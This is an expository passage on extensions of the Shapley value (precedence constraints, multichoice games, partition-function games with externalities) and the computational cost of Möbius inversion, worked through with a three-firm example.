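Their least-squares method also works when coalitions are missing, since it needs only the remaining corners and edges of the cube. It gives the three firms 8.4, 8.2 and 2.4 instead of 8, 8 and 3 because it weights the edges differently. Two of the three feasible orders begin with the dairy, so Faigle and Kern give that first step a weight of 2/3, while least squares gives it 3/5.

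### Precedence or permission?

If the dairy can refuse to let the bakery in, it should presumably profit from the bakery's dependence. The permission value, which Robert Gilles, Guillermo Owen and René van den Brink introduced in 1992, covers this case. It gives each coalition the worth of its largest feasible part, so B and BC are included again with a worth of 0, and then takes the Shapley value of this new game. The nonzero dividends are still 6, 10, 6 and −3, but the members of each coalition now share its dividend equally, which gives payoffs of 13, 4 and 2.

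Faigle and Kern regard the two models as formally similar, with complementary interpretations of the constraint. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, list the axioms for the permission value. One axiom says that if adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth, a player who gives permission must get at least as much as any player who needs it from them. Faigle and Kern's value can violate this axiom, as it does in the example of the two builders.

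Algaba and van den Brink also object to the effect of irrelevant players. The bakery contributes nothing to the dividend of AC, yet it affects how the dairy and the haulier share it. Because the bakery has to come after the dairy, the dairy tends to arrive early and gets only 2 of the 6. If seven more firms that never contribute anything are added in a chain after the bakery, each able to join only after the one before it, the dairy's share falls to a tenth of the 6, or 0.6.

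The hierarchical solution, which Algaba and others proposed in 2017, avoids this by dividing each coalition's dividend using only the order among its own members. The dairy and the haulier may arrive in either order, so they get 3 each from AC. The other shares stay the same, and the payoffs are 9, 8 and 2.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value without the constraint | 11 | 6 | 2 |
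| Faigle and Kern | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Least squares | 8.4 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| Hierarchical solution | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Permission value | 13 | 4 | 2 |

The dairy and the haulier can earn 12 without the bakery. Faigle and Kern's value and the hierarchical solution each give the pair 11, and least squares gives them 10.8, so these three divisions lie outside the core. The permission value lies inside the core, but so do some absurd divisions, such as payoffs of 100, −81 and 0, which add up to 19 and give every feasible coalition at least its worth. The bakery's payoff has no lower limit in the core, because every feasible coalition that contains the bakery also contains the dairy.

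Faigle, Grabisch and colleagues show in *Games on concept lattices* when the core is bounded for families of coalitions that contain the intersection of any two of their members. First, no group of players may be inseparable. Second, it must be possible to give every feasible coalition except ∅ and N a positive weight so that the weights of the coalitions containing each player add up to 1. The bakery belongs to only one such coalition, AB, which would need a weight of 1. A and AC could not then have positive weights, because they share the dairy with AB, so the core is unbounded.

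### Several levels of participation

We can also read the six feasible coalitions as a game with two players. If the dairy and the bakery are departments of one food company, the company can stay out (level 0), sell cheese (level 1) or sell cheese and bread (level 2). The haulier is either out or in. The poset is a three-by-two grid, with the same worths as before.

| | Company at 0 | Company at 1 | Company at 2 |
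|---|---|---|---|
| Haulier out | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Haulier in | 0 | 12 | 19 |

This is a multichoice game, in which each player chooses one of several ordered levels. Faigle and Kern handle such games by treating every level above 0 as a separate player who can join only after the level below. Their value gives the company 8 for its first level and another 8 for its second, and gives the haulier 3.

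The levels can represent something other than effort. Grabisch and Labreuche mention voters who can oppose a bill, abstain or support it, which gives 3ⁿ possible outcomes for n voters instead of 2ⁿ. A player's actions also don't have to form a chain. In an example by Grabisch and Lange, a gardener can water, prune, weed lightly or weed carefully. Careful weeding includes light weeding, but no other two actions are comparable. The gardener has two choices for watering, two for pruning and three for weeding, which give a lattice of 12 possible combinations.

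T. E. S. Raghavan and Chih-Ru Hsiao proposed the first Shapley value for multichoice games in 1993. According to *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games* (2017), they adapted the weighted Shapley values by giving weights to levels instead of players, with larger weights for higher levels. Each dividend belongs to a list of required levels, one for each player. The players share it in proportion to the weights of those levels, and nothing goes to the levels below.

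Hsiao and Raghavan require all players to have the same number of levels, so we give the haulier a second level, say a night service, that never adds anything. We give level 1 a weight of 1 and level 2 a weight of 2. The company and the haulier split the dividend of 6 equally, since it requires level 1 from both. The charge of −3 requires level 2 from the company and level 1 from the haulier, so the company bears 2 and the haulier bears 1. The company gets 9 for its first level and 8 for its second, and the haulier gets 2. With other weights, the haulier can get anything between 1.5 and 3.

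Grabisch and Lange ask what these weights mean, since the worths already describe what each level can achieve. Faigle and Kern's value has no such weights, but adding the useless night service changes its payoffs from 8, 8 and 3 to 9, 7.5 and 2.5, because the company's first level now arrives late more often. Hsiao and Raghavan's value would match these figures with weights of 1 and 5. Grabisch and Lange report that in other games no weights make the two values agree.

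Their own value compares a player's participation at level k with not participating at all, and it considers only cases in which every other player is either out or at the top level. If n is the number of players and h is the number of others at the top, the payoff for level k is

Φ(kᵢ) = Σ h!(n − h − 1)!/n! · [v(x, kᵢ) − v(x, 0ᵢ)],

where x runs over these extreme choices of the others. For two players, both weights are 1/2. The company gets (6 + 12)/2 = 9 at level 1 and (16 + 19)/2 = 17.5 at level 2, and the haulier gets (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. The 17.5 already includes the 9, so the step to level 2 is worth 8.5.

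Grabisch and Lange derive this formula from axioms close to Shapley's, together with an invariance axiom. Under this axiom, if one game is a copy of another with a player's levels shifted up by one, the player's payoff for level k in the first game must equal the payoff for level k − 1 in the second. This makes the weights independent of k. The formula divides each dividend equally among all players who take part, whatever their levels.

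The rule therefore needs the worths of only a few coalitions, but it ignores some differences between games. If the company at level 1 and the haulier could earn only 8 together instead of 12, the rule would still give the haulier 1.5. Under Faigle and Kern's value, the haulier's payoff would fall from 3 to 5/3, because the haulier joins while the company is at level 1 in one of the three feasible orders.

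Grabisch and Lange argue that averaging over orders becomes impractical. Five players with three levels each, not counting 0, give 15!/(3!)⁵ = 168,168,000 maximal chains, which are routes from nobody to full participation that go up one level at a time. Their formula needs only 32 worths for each payoff. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the average can be computed without listing the chains. In a grid, a formula gives the number of chains through each step, and this grid has only 3,840 steps. Averaging is harder under precedence constraints without such a regular shape, because counting the feasible orders is itself a hard problem.

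*Marginalism, Egalitarianism and Efficiency in Multi-Choice Games* proposes new values that satisfy multi-efficiency, a condition that earlier values fail. It requires the payoffs for levels up to k to add up to what the players earn when they all participate at level k, or at their highest level if that is lower. In our game, the level-1 payoffs should add up to 12, but they total 11 under Faigle and Kern's value and 10.5 under Grabisch and Lange's. One way to get 12 is to average only over orders in which both players reach level 1 before the company goes further. For level 1, the company then gets 9 and the haulier 3, and the company gets the remaining 7 for moving to level 2.

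### When several players arrive at once

Under a precedence constraint, the union and the intersection of two feasible coalitions are always feasible. Faigle and colleagues no longer require unions to be feasible. They describe each player by a set of attributes, such as membership cards, and a coalition is feasible if it consists of all the players who share certain attributes. A player who had those attributes but was left out would have a reason to join. The feasible coalitions form a concept lattice, and every finite lattice has the same structure as some concept lattice.

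In one example, player 1 owns a patent and players 2 to 6 want to sell the patented product in three markets. A player's attributes are the markets it cannot enter. The patent owner does not sell, so it has all three attributes and belongs to every feasible coalition.

| Feasible coalition | 1 | 12 | 13 | 123 | 135 | 1246 | everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 6 | 20 | 16 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 60 |

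Sellers 4 and 6 can enter the same markets, so every feasible coalition contains both or neither. Faigle and colleagues average over maximal chains, as before, but players who arrive in the same step share the increase equally. In the chain 1, 12, 1246, 123456, seller 2 gets 14, sellers 4 and 6 get 5 each, and sellers 3 and 5 get 15 each. Averaged over all four maximal chains, the payoffs of sellers 2 to 6 are about 13.7, 11.8, 8.6, 11.4 and 8.6, and the patent owner still gets 6.

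This is the only value that satisfies the five axioms. On a single chain, the axioms lead to equal shares at each step, which seems reasonable when nothing distinguishes the new arrivals. A decomposition axiom extends the result to lattices by requiring the payoffs on a lattice to be the plain average of the payoffs on its maximal chains. But this axiom is nearly the definition of the value, so the uniqueness theorem adds little to the case for using it.

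### Counting paths

Forré and Jansma work with directed acyclic multigraphs and don't use orders of arrival. These graphs consist of points joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A Hasse diagram with its lines pointing upwards is one example. "Multigraph" means that several parallel arrows may join the same two points. The players are the roots, the points with no arrows leading to them.

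Dividends work as before, except that one point now lies below another if arrows lead from the first to the second, directly or indirectly. Parallel arrows make no difference, since each lower point counts only once. The worths need not be single numbers, because the inversion only adds and subtracts them. For example, they could be pairs listing a coalition's profit and emissions.

Parallel arrows do matter when it comes to sharing the dividends. Let π(r, y) be the number of paths from the root r to the point y, and π(y) the number of paths to y from all roots together. Then

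Sh_r = Σ a(y) · π(r, y)/π(y), over all points y.

On a Boolean lattice, Forré and Jansma leave out the empty coalition, so the roots are the single players. A path from a player to a coalition of s players adds the other s − 1 members one by one, so there are (s − 1)! such paths. This number is the same for every member, so each gets 1/s of the coalition's dividend, as under the Shapley value. In the three-firm game, two paths lead from A to ABC, one through AB and one through AC, and six paths lead to ABC from all three firms.

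Linearity and two new axioms single out this formula:

- weak elements: removing points with a dividend of 0, other than roots, changes no payoffs;
- flat hierarchy: if there is nothing between the roots and the points above them, the roots share each dividend in proportion to their numbers of arrows.

Removing a point replaces each pair of an incoming and an outgoing arrow with a single arrow, so the number of paths between the remaining points stays the same. To prove uniqueness, Forré and Jansma write the game as a sum of unanimity games. In the unanimity game of a point y, every other point has a dividend of 0, so they can remove everything except y and the roots. Each path from a root to y is then a single arrow, and the flat hierarchy axiom gives the shares. In the unanimity game of ABC, for example, removing the three pairs leaves two parallel arrows from each firm to ABC, so each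 firm gets a third.

The formula is particularly simple for trees, such as a diagram of the phrases in a sentence. Each word has exactly one path to every phrase that contains it, so the words share a phrase's dividend equally.

### Chains against paths

Forré and Jansma compare the two rules on a small tree. Players a, b and c each earn 1 alone. The only feasible pair is ab, which earns 2, and all three players together earn 7. The dividend of ab is 0, and the dividend of abc is 7 − 3 = 4. Each player has one path to abc, so each receives 1 + 4/3 = 7/3 under the path rule.

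Faigle and colleagues' rule averages over three chains.

| Chain | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, ab, abc | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| b, ab, abc | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| c, abc | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 5/3 | 5/3 | 11/3 |

Player c gets more because c arrives last in two of the three chains. Forré and Jansma object that the pair ab achieves nothing that a and b could not achieve separately, so its existence should not affect the payoffs. If the pair could not form, the chain rule would also give each player 7/3. The objection is good if the lattice only lists the possible coalitions. But if the lattice describes how the players actually come together, and all three routes are equally likely, then c usually joins last and its expected contribution is 11/3.

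The path rule avoids the problem in this tree, but idle points can affect it too. Suppose firms a and c earn 6 together and nothing separately. Both rules pay each firm 3. Now suppose a must complete one of two pilot projects before it can work with c, and neither project earns anything. There are now two paths from a and one from c, so the path rule pays 4 to a and 2 to c. The weak elements axiom lets us remove the pilot projects, but two parallel arrows from a remain, and the payoffs stay the same. If the two firms are the only players, the chain rule instead pays 2 to a and 4 to c, since c arrives last in two of three chains.

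Forré and Jansma also allow other weights on the arrows. In their tree, if c receives 2/3 of the dividend of abc and ab receives 1/3, which a and b split equally, the payoffs match those of the chain rule. The two rules therefore use the same dividends and differ only in the weights on the arrows.

### Roots and rival outcomes

The path rule runs into a greater difficulty when the bakery must wait for the dairy. The roots are A and C. The dairy has the only path to AB, one of the two paths to AC and two of the three paths to ABC, so it gets 6 + 10 + 3 − 2 = 17. The haulier gets 3 − 1 = 2. The bakery gets nothing because it is not a root, even though it adds 7 or 10 whenever it joins. For three separate firms this division is unacceptable, whatever one thinks of the dairy's bargaining position. For a food company with two levels, 17 is a sensible total, between Faigle and Kern's 16 and Grabisch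 and Lange's 17.5.

In another of Forré and Jansma's examples, the partial order is not a lattice. Two players face two puzzles, and each player can solve only one. Player a is worth 2 alone and player b is worth 1. If a takes the first puzzle and b the second, they earn 4, and if they swap puzzles, they earn 5. The two assignments have dividends of 4 − 3 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2. Each player has one path to each assignment, so the players split each dividend equally. Player a gets 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 and player b gets 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5.

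Forré and Jansma consider this the fairest attribution, because the players differ only in what they earn alone, and their payoffs differ by the same amount. But the payoffs add up to 6, and no assignment earns more than 5. Their version of efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to the sum of all dividends. That sum equals the worth of the grand coalition if there is a single point at the top, but here there are two, and the players can reach only one of them. If they choose the better assignment, applying the path rule to it and the points below it gives payoffs of 3 and 2, which add up to the 5 that the assignment earns.

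## What if a coalition's worth depends on how the other players are grouped?

Until now, the dairy has earned 6 on its own whether or not the bakery and the haulier worked together. Suppose instead that when the bakery and the haulier team up, they bring in cheese from another region and sell it at cost to attract bread customers. They still earn 4 between them, but the dairy's profit falls from 6 to 3. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. Externalities can also be positive. If two fishing firms merge and catch less, a third firm finds more fish.

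A coalitional game assigns only one number v(A) to A, and here neither 6 nor 3 is right in all circumstances. Shapley interpreted v(S) as what the members of S can be sure of, which would make v(A) equal to 3. Using 3 instead of 6 lowers the dairy's Shapley value by 1 and raises the other two players' values by 0.5 each. To record both numbers, we have to specify how the outsiders are grouped, which means attaching worths to partitions.

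### The lattice of partitions

Partitions have a natural order in which one lies below another if each of its groups, or blocks, fits inside a block of the other. The bottom partition keeps all players separate, and the top one puts them in a single block. Each step up merges two blocks. Three players have five partitions, which form a lattice with three incomparable elements in the middle. Four players have 15 partitions, and ten players have 115,975 partitions but only 1,024 coalitions.

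The Möbius function from a partition with b blocks to the single block is

μ = (−1)^(b−1) (b − 1)!

Blocks never split on the way up, so they behave like b players, and it is enough to prove the formula for b separate players. Ardila does this by counting colourings. Let each player choose one of q colours, and put players with the same colour in the same block. All the colours differ in q(q − 1)…(q − b + 1) of the colourings. For a partition P with |P| blocks, there are q^|P| colourings in which the members of each block match, including those in which several blocks share a colour. This is a running total over P and everything above it, so inversion gives

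q(q − 1)…(q − b + 1) = Σ μ(0, P) q^|P|, over all partitions P,

where 0 stands for the partition at the bottom. Only the single block contributes a multiple of q itself, so its weight is the coefficient of q on the left, which is (−1)(−2)…(−(b − 1)). For three players, the left side is q³ − 3q² + 2q. The 2 is the weight from bottom to top, and the −3 combines the weights of −1 for the three partitions in between.

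For a partition Q below the top, the product theorem gives one such factor for each block of Q, with b replaced by the number of pieces that merge to form that block. Every weight on the cube of coalitions is 1 or −1, but the weight from the bottom to the top of the partition lattice is −6 for four players and −362,880 for ten.

### Games that have only a total

In *Global Games*, Gilboa and Lehrer study games that assign a worth to each partition as a whole. They have in mind public goods that benefit everyone together, such as environmental clean-up and medical research. For example, three villages on a river could measure their total benefit from cleaning it against what they achieve separately.

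| Partition | All separate | AB and C | AC and B | BC and A | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Dividend | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The top dividend is 12 − 6 − 3 − 0 + 2 × 0 = 3. The coefficient 2 makes no difference here because the bottom total is 0. If the villages received an extra 10 however they organised themselves, the calculation would be 22 − 16 − 13 − 10 + 2 × 10, which is again 3.

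To divide the 12, Gilboa and Lehrer build an ordinary coalitional game in which a coalition's worth is the total benefit when that coalition forms and everyone else stays separate. The Shapley value of this game gives the villages 5.5, 4 and 2.5. With three players, this method uses every partition, but with four it leaves out the three partitions into two pairs. With ten players, it uses only 1,014 of the 115,975 partitions.

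*Two families of values for global cooperative games* (Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six players. A project succeeds, and is worth 1, only if players 2 and 3 work together and players 4, 5 and 6 work together. Player 1 isn't needed. Gilboa and Lehrer's value assigns 0.2 to each of the other five, because among the partitions it uses, only those with all five in one block meet the condition. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues find this equal split unsatisfactory, since a group of three is often harder to bring together than a pair.

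*The Partition Lattice Value for Global Cooperative Games* (2024), by the same authors, looks at the last merger before success. This merger can join the pair in one way or complete the trio in three, depending on who was still apart. The trio therefore gets 3/4 of the worth and the pair 1/4, or 0.25 and 0.125 per member. This value and Gilboa and Lehrer's give the same payoffs for the three villages, but they can rank players very differently. In one of the paper's examples, with five players and a total of 43, player 1 has the second-highest payoff under Gilboa and Lehrer's value (8.9) and the lowest under the new one (about 7.3).

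The new value heavily favours large groups. A block of t players can split in two in 2ᵗ⁻¹ − 1 ways, so if a project needs a block of ten and a separate pair, the ten get 511/512 of the worth, and each of them receives about a hundred times as much as a member of the pair. The difficulty of reaching agreement in larger groups hardly justifies this ratio.

### Embedded coalitions

A global game gives only the total that everyone earns together. If the bakery and the haulier team up, the three firms earn 4 + 3 = 7, but we can't tell from the total that the dairy suffers. To keep this information, we need a worth for each embedded coalition, a coalition S together with a partition P that has S as a block. A rule that assigns these worths is a game in partition function form. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*,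 credit Thrall and Lucas with the first formal description, in 1963. The number of embedded coalitions rises from 10 for three players to 562,595 for ten.

Möbius inversion needs an order on embedded coalitions. In *The lattice of embedded subsets*, Grabisch (2010) remarks that for decades nobody had clearly defined one. He puts (S, P) below (S′, P′) if S is contained in S′ and P lies below P′ in the lattice of partitions. Adding an artificial bottom element of worth 0 makes this order a lattice. The weight between two embedded coalitions is the partition lattice's weight between their partitions.

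The outsiders therefore merge as we go up. One could equally let them split. De Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, do this implicitly in the unanimity games that they use for a proof. There, (S, P) lies below (S′, P′) if S is contained in S′ and every block of outsiders in P′ fits inside a block of P. Both orders give dividends for the three firms:

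| Coalition | Other firms | Worth | Dividend if outsiders merge going up | Dividend if outsiders split going up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | apart | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| A | together | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| B | apart | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | together | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | apart | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | C | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| AC | B | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| BC | A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ABC | none | 19 | 0 | −3 |

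In Grabisch's order, the top dividend is the worth of ABC, minus the worths in the three partitions with two blocks, plus twice the worths of the separate firms:

19 − (16 + 12 + 4) − (3 + 4 + 0) + 2(6 + 4 + 0) = 0.

The dividend of −3 for the dairy facing BC is the externality itself. Since that embedded coalition lies below ABC, the running total at ABC includes the dairy's loss, even though nobody undercuts the dairy when all three firms work together. The top dividend must therefore include 3 to cancel the loss, which offsets the earlier −3 for the overlap between shops and lorries and leaves a top dividend of 0. In the other order, the top dividend is still −3. Both columns add up to 19, and all ten worths can be reconstructed from either one, so the inversion itself gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

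Grabisch's lattice also lacks the nonzero additive games that the cube has. On the cube, a list of payoffs defines an additive game, in which a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' payoffs. Any two coalitions then satisfy v(x) + v(y) = v(x ∨ y) + v(x ∧ y), where x ∨ y is their least upper bound and x ∧ y is their greatest lower bound. Suppose we give the three firms payoffs p, q and r on Grabisch's lattice. Let x be AB with C outside, and y be A with BC outside. Their least upper bound is ABC, and their greatest lower bound is A with B and C separate. The equation becomes (p + q) + p = (p + q + r) + p, so r must be 0, and the same argument applies to p and q. Grabisch proves that with more than two players the only additive game on this lattice is the one in which every worth is 0. We can still divide the 19 among the firms, but the division no longer corresponds to an additive game.

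### Dividing the 19 when outsiders matter

Myerson proposed the first extension of the Shapley value to these games in 1977. He kept Shapley's three axioms but adapted the efficiency axiom to partitions. The adapted axiom requires the members of any carrier to share the whole worth of the grand coalition. A set S is a carrier if the worth of any embedded coalition stays the same when we remove the players outside S from the coalition and split every block of the partition into its members inside S and its members outside.

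These axioms imply that the dividends in Grabisch's order are shared equally. In the unanimity game of (S, P), S is a carrier, and so is S together with any other block of P. The members of S therefore share everything, and every other block gets 0 in total. By symmetry, players in the same block get equal amounts, so each member of S receives 1/|S| and all others receive nothing. For the three firms, the dairy gets 6 − 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, the bakery gets 4 + 3 = 7 and the haulier gets 3.

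De Clippel and Serrano start from marginal contributions. If the haulier leaves the dairy and joins the bakery, the dairy's worth falls from 12 to 3. They split this loss of 9 into two steps. When the haulier leaves and stays alone, the dairy loses 12 − 6 = 6, which is the haulier's intrinsic marginal contribution. When the haulier then joins the bakery, the dairy loses 6 − 3 = 3, which is an externality. Under their marginality axiom, a player's payoff may depend only on that player's intrinsic marginal contributions.

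Together with efficiency and anonymity (payoffs do not depend on names), this axiom gives the externality-free value. It is the Shapley value of the game in which each coalition has its worth when all outsiders are separate, so the firms get 11, 6 and 2. The dairy's worth of 3 when it faces BC doesn't affect any payoff, not even the dairy's. It doesn't appear in the intrinsic contributions of the bakery or the haulier, so their payoffs can't depend on it. The three payoffs always add up to 19, so the dairy's payoff can't depend on it either. Splitting each dividend in the last column of the table equally among the members of its coalition gives the same payoffs.

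Macho-Stadler and colleagues average over the possible groupings of the outsiders. In the value they proposed in 2007, the worth of S in a partition P has the weight

Π (|T| − 1)!/(n − |S|)!, where T runs over the other blocks of P.

The numerators are the absolute values of the partition lattice's Möbius weights from the bottom. If the outsiders arrive one at a time, and the k-th stays alone with probability 1/k or otherwise joins an existing group with probability proportional to that group's size, then the weight of P is the probability that they end up grouped as in P. With two outsiders, both groupings have probability 1/2, so the dairy alone is worth 4.5 on average. The Shapley value of the averaged game is 10.5, 6.25 and 2.25.

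McQuillin's value (2009) uses the worth of each coalition when all the outsiders form a single coalition. *Steady Marginality* (2011) describes this value as the opposite extreme from the externality-free value, because the worths it uses include every externality from mergers among outsiders.

| Value | Worth used for the dairy alone | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 6 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
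| Macho-Stadler and colleagues | 4.5 | 10.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| McQuillin | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Myerson | 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

*Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities* (2019) compares five extensions and notes that all except Myerson's convert the game into an ordinary one and then apply the Shapley value. With only three players, we can also write Myerson's value this way, but a single player's two possible worths are combined with weights 2 and −1 instead of being averaged. The dairy alone then counts as worth 2 × 3 − 6 = 0, although it never earns less than 3.

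Because of the negative weight, Myerson's value would pay the dairy 1 less if the dairy's worth with the others apart rose from 6 to 9 and nothing else changed. De Clippel and Serrano's monotonicity axiom rules this out by requiring that a player's payoff never fall when none of its contributions, externalities included, falls. Any efficient and anonymous value that satisfies the axiom must give the dairy between 10 and 11, the bakery between 6 and 6.5 and the haulier between 2 and 2.5. Myerson's payoffs lie outside all three ranges.

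De Clippel and Serrano treat the externality-free value as a reference point and the distance from it to the bounds as the largest acceptable transfer for externalities. They compare these transfers to Pigouvian taxes, which charge people for the harm they cause. In this game, however, the victim, the dairy, can lose up to 1 because the threat of harm weakens its position.

Macho-Stadler and colleagues use two three-player games to illustrate another difficulty. In both, all three players together earn 1, and the only other coalition that can earn anything is player 1 alone, who also earns 1. Player 1 can do so only if players 2 and 3 are together in the first game, and only if they are apart in the second. Myerson's value gives payoffs of 1, 0 and 0 in the first game and 0, 1/2 and 1/2 in the second. Players 2 and 3 get nothing in the first game, although they decide whether player 1 can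 earn anything alone. The averaged value gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in both games. Macho-Stadler and colleagues require this consistency in an axiom called similar influence: the payoffs to players 2 and 3 must not depend on whether player 1 needs them to be together or apart.

Sometimes the choice of value makes no difference. In an example that de Clippel and Serrano take from Eric Maskin, any two of three players can produce a public good. The pairs earn 12, 13 and 14, all three players together earn 24, and a player left out of a pair gets 9 from using the good for free. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0. All four values in the table give the players 7.5, 8 and 8.5. Each player gains 9 when the other two merge, so the externality strengthens all three positions equally and cancels out.

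### Why no single value has prevailed

Without externalities, all these values reduce to the Shapley value, so we can't use ordinary games to choose between them. We can't choose by requiring equal sharing of dividends either. Macho-Stadler and colleagues show that every value obtained by averaging over partitions and then applying the Shapley value also shares certain dividends equally, if we define the dividends with the same weights as the average. The values differ in how dividends are defined, which depends on the order and on the weights for outsiders.

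The same order can lead to different values. Equal sharing in Grabisch's order gives Myerson's value, but Grabisch and Funaki obtained a different value from the same lattice by using its maximal chains (nine for three players, 72 for four). Methods that average over the outsiders' groupings also differ once there are more than two outsiders. For one firm facing three others, Macho-Stadler and colleagues give a weight of 1/3 to the grouping that puts all three together and 1/6 to each of the other four. The 2005 value of Albizuri, Arin and Rubio gives each of the five groupings a weight of 1/5.

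Facts about the players can sometimes determine which value to use. If the dairy walks out and the other two firms are likely to carry on together, its fallback is 3, which favours McQuillin's value. If its departure would end all cooperation, the fallback is 6. De Clippel and Serrano observe that known bargaining procedures lead to the externality-free value because a player whose proposal fails leaves on its own, and that other rules for such players would lead to other values. For climate agreements, the choice depends on whether countries that stay out would act separately or form a bloc. In *Sharing the surplus* (2004), Macho-Stadler and colleagues used these agreements to illustrate their own value.

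Externalities can also undermine the assumption that everyone should cooperate. Suppose three firms earn 4 each when separate. If any two merge, they earn 9 together and the third earns only 1. If all three merge, they earn 11. Each merger increases the combined earnings of the firms involved, first from 8 to 9 and then from 10 to 11, but the total for all three falls from the original 12 to 11. All these values define efficiency as dividing the full worth of the grand coalition, so they would divide only the 11.

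## How much does the calculation cost, and how does error in the data spread?

Even without externalities, a game with 20 players has 1,048,576 worths. The dividend of a group of s players adds and subtracts 2ˢ worths, one for each coalition within the group. With n players, the dividends of all groups have 3ⁿ terms in total, because each player can be in both the group and the coalition, in the group only, or in neither. That is 27 terms for three firms and about 3.5 billion for 20 players. Much of this work is repetition, since the formula for ABC, for example, contains the whole formula for AB with its signs reversed.

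### One player at a time

The fast Möbius transform avoids the repetition by taking differences with respect to one player at a time. We start with the dairy. For each coalition that includes the dairy, we take its entry and subtract the entry for the same coalition without the dairy. We then do the same for the bakery, using the new entries, and finally for the haulier.

| Coalition | ∅ | A | B | AB | C | AC | BC | ABC |
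|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 19 |
| After A's step | 0 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 15 |
| After B's step | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| After C's step | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −3 |

The last row contains the dividends. After the first step, the entries for the four coalitions that include the dairy are its marginal contributions of 6, 12, 12 and 15. After the second step, the entry at ABC is 3, which is the interaction between the dairy and the bakery when the haulier is present.

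Each step takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions, one for each edge of the cube in that player's direction. The total is n·2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 12 for the three firms and about 10.5 million for 20 players. The steps can come in any order, and each new entry can overwrite the old one, so the calculation needs no extra memory.

*Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum* (Alman and Li, 2025) traces the method to Frank Yates, who published it in 1937. The method works for any transform that applies the same small rule for each player to every pair of entries that differ only in whether that player is included. If x is the entry without the player and y the entry with the player, the Möbius rule replaces (x, y) with (x, y − x). The rule (x, x + y) turns dividends back into worths, and the rule ((x + y)/2, y − x) gives the Banzhaf interaction indices.

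Fewer, longer steps suit parallel computers. Splitting 20 players into two halves and applying the direct sums to each half in turn takes two rounds and about 121 million terms. With N = 2ⁿ coalitions, the number of terms in two rounds grows like N^1.293. Alman and Li lowered the exponent to 1.2495, and *Improved Depth-2 Linear Circuits for Disjointness via Quenched Lyapunov Exponents* (2026) continues this work.

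The step-by-step method also works on other lattices. When the bakery could join only after the dairy, the six feasible coalitions formed a grid, with three levels for the food company and two for the haulier. We subtract level 1 from level 2 and then level 0 from level 1 in the company's direction, and then subtract in the haulier's direction. These seven subtractions give the dividends 6, 0, 10, 6 and −3. In 2012, Andreas Björklund and colleagues proved that the calculation on a lattice with v elements, n of them join-irreducible, takes at most a fixed multiple of vn operations. For example, the partitions of ten players form a lattice of 115,975 elements, but only 45 are join-irreducible, those that put one pair together and leave everyone else alone.

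### Can the transform be faster still?

The number of subtractions, n·2ⁿ⁻¹, equals ½N log₂ N. The number of operations in the fast Fourier transform has the same form. Several results in autumn 2026 reduced that number by a tiny power of the logarithm, and in November OpenAI proved the minimum. The proof checker Lean has verified the bounds. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the minimum is about N√(log N) operations, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, where an operation is a weighted sum of two earlier values. The theorem covers the Fourier transform on the cube, also called the Walsh–Hadamard transform, whose rule replaces (x, y) by (x + y, x − y).

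The Möbius transform has a different rule, but a short calculation carries the theorem over. Rescaling the entries and applying the Walsh–Hadamard rule three times gives

(3x, 5y) → (3x + 5y, 3x − 5y)

(3x + 5y, 6x − 10y) → (9x − 5y, −3x + 15y)

(27x − 15y, −3x + 15y) → (24x, 30x − 30y).

Dividing the first entry by 24 and the second by −30 gives (x, y − x), which is the Möbius rule. Operations in different players' directions commute, so we can carry out each stage for all players before starting the next. The Möbius transform therefore takes at most three Walsh–Hadamard transforms plus some rescaling.

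The lower bound for the Walsh–Hadamard transform also applies to the Möbius transform. The steps (x, y) → (x + y, y) → (x + y, −2y) → (x + y, x − y) build a Walsh–Hadamard transform from two running totals and a rescaling, and a running total is a Möbius transform with some signs changed before and after. If the Möbius transform needed far fewer than N√(log N) operations, the Walsh–Hadamard transform would too.

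None of this helps in practice. Maier estimates that for a million values, the new method could reduce the work by at most a factor of four to five, ignoring its unknown constants. Using three transforms instead of one would cancel most of that gain, and with 20 players the scale factors would reach 30²⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic can't handle accurately.

### The worths are the obstacle

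A computer can do 10.5 million subtractions in a fraction of a second. Obtaining the worths is usually much harder, since each one may require a market study, a simulation or a run of a large model. With 50 players there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ worths, and collecting them at a million per second would take 36 years.

If nothing is known about the game, an exact method must use the worth of every coalition except the empty one, whose worth v(∅) is always 0. Each of these worths has a non-zero weight in every player's Shapley value. If a method skipped one coalition, its answer would stay the same when that coalition's worth changed, but the correct answer would not. Faster exact methods therefore need games with some known structure.

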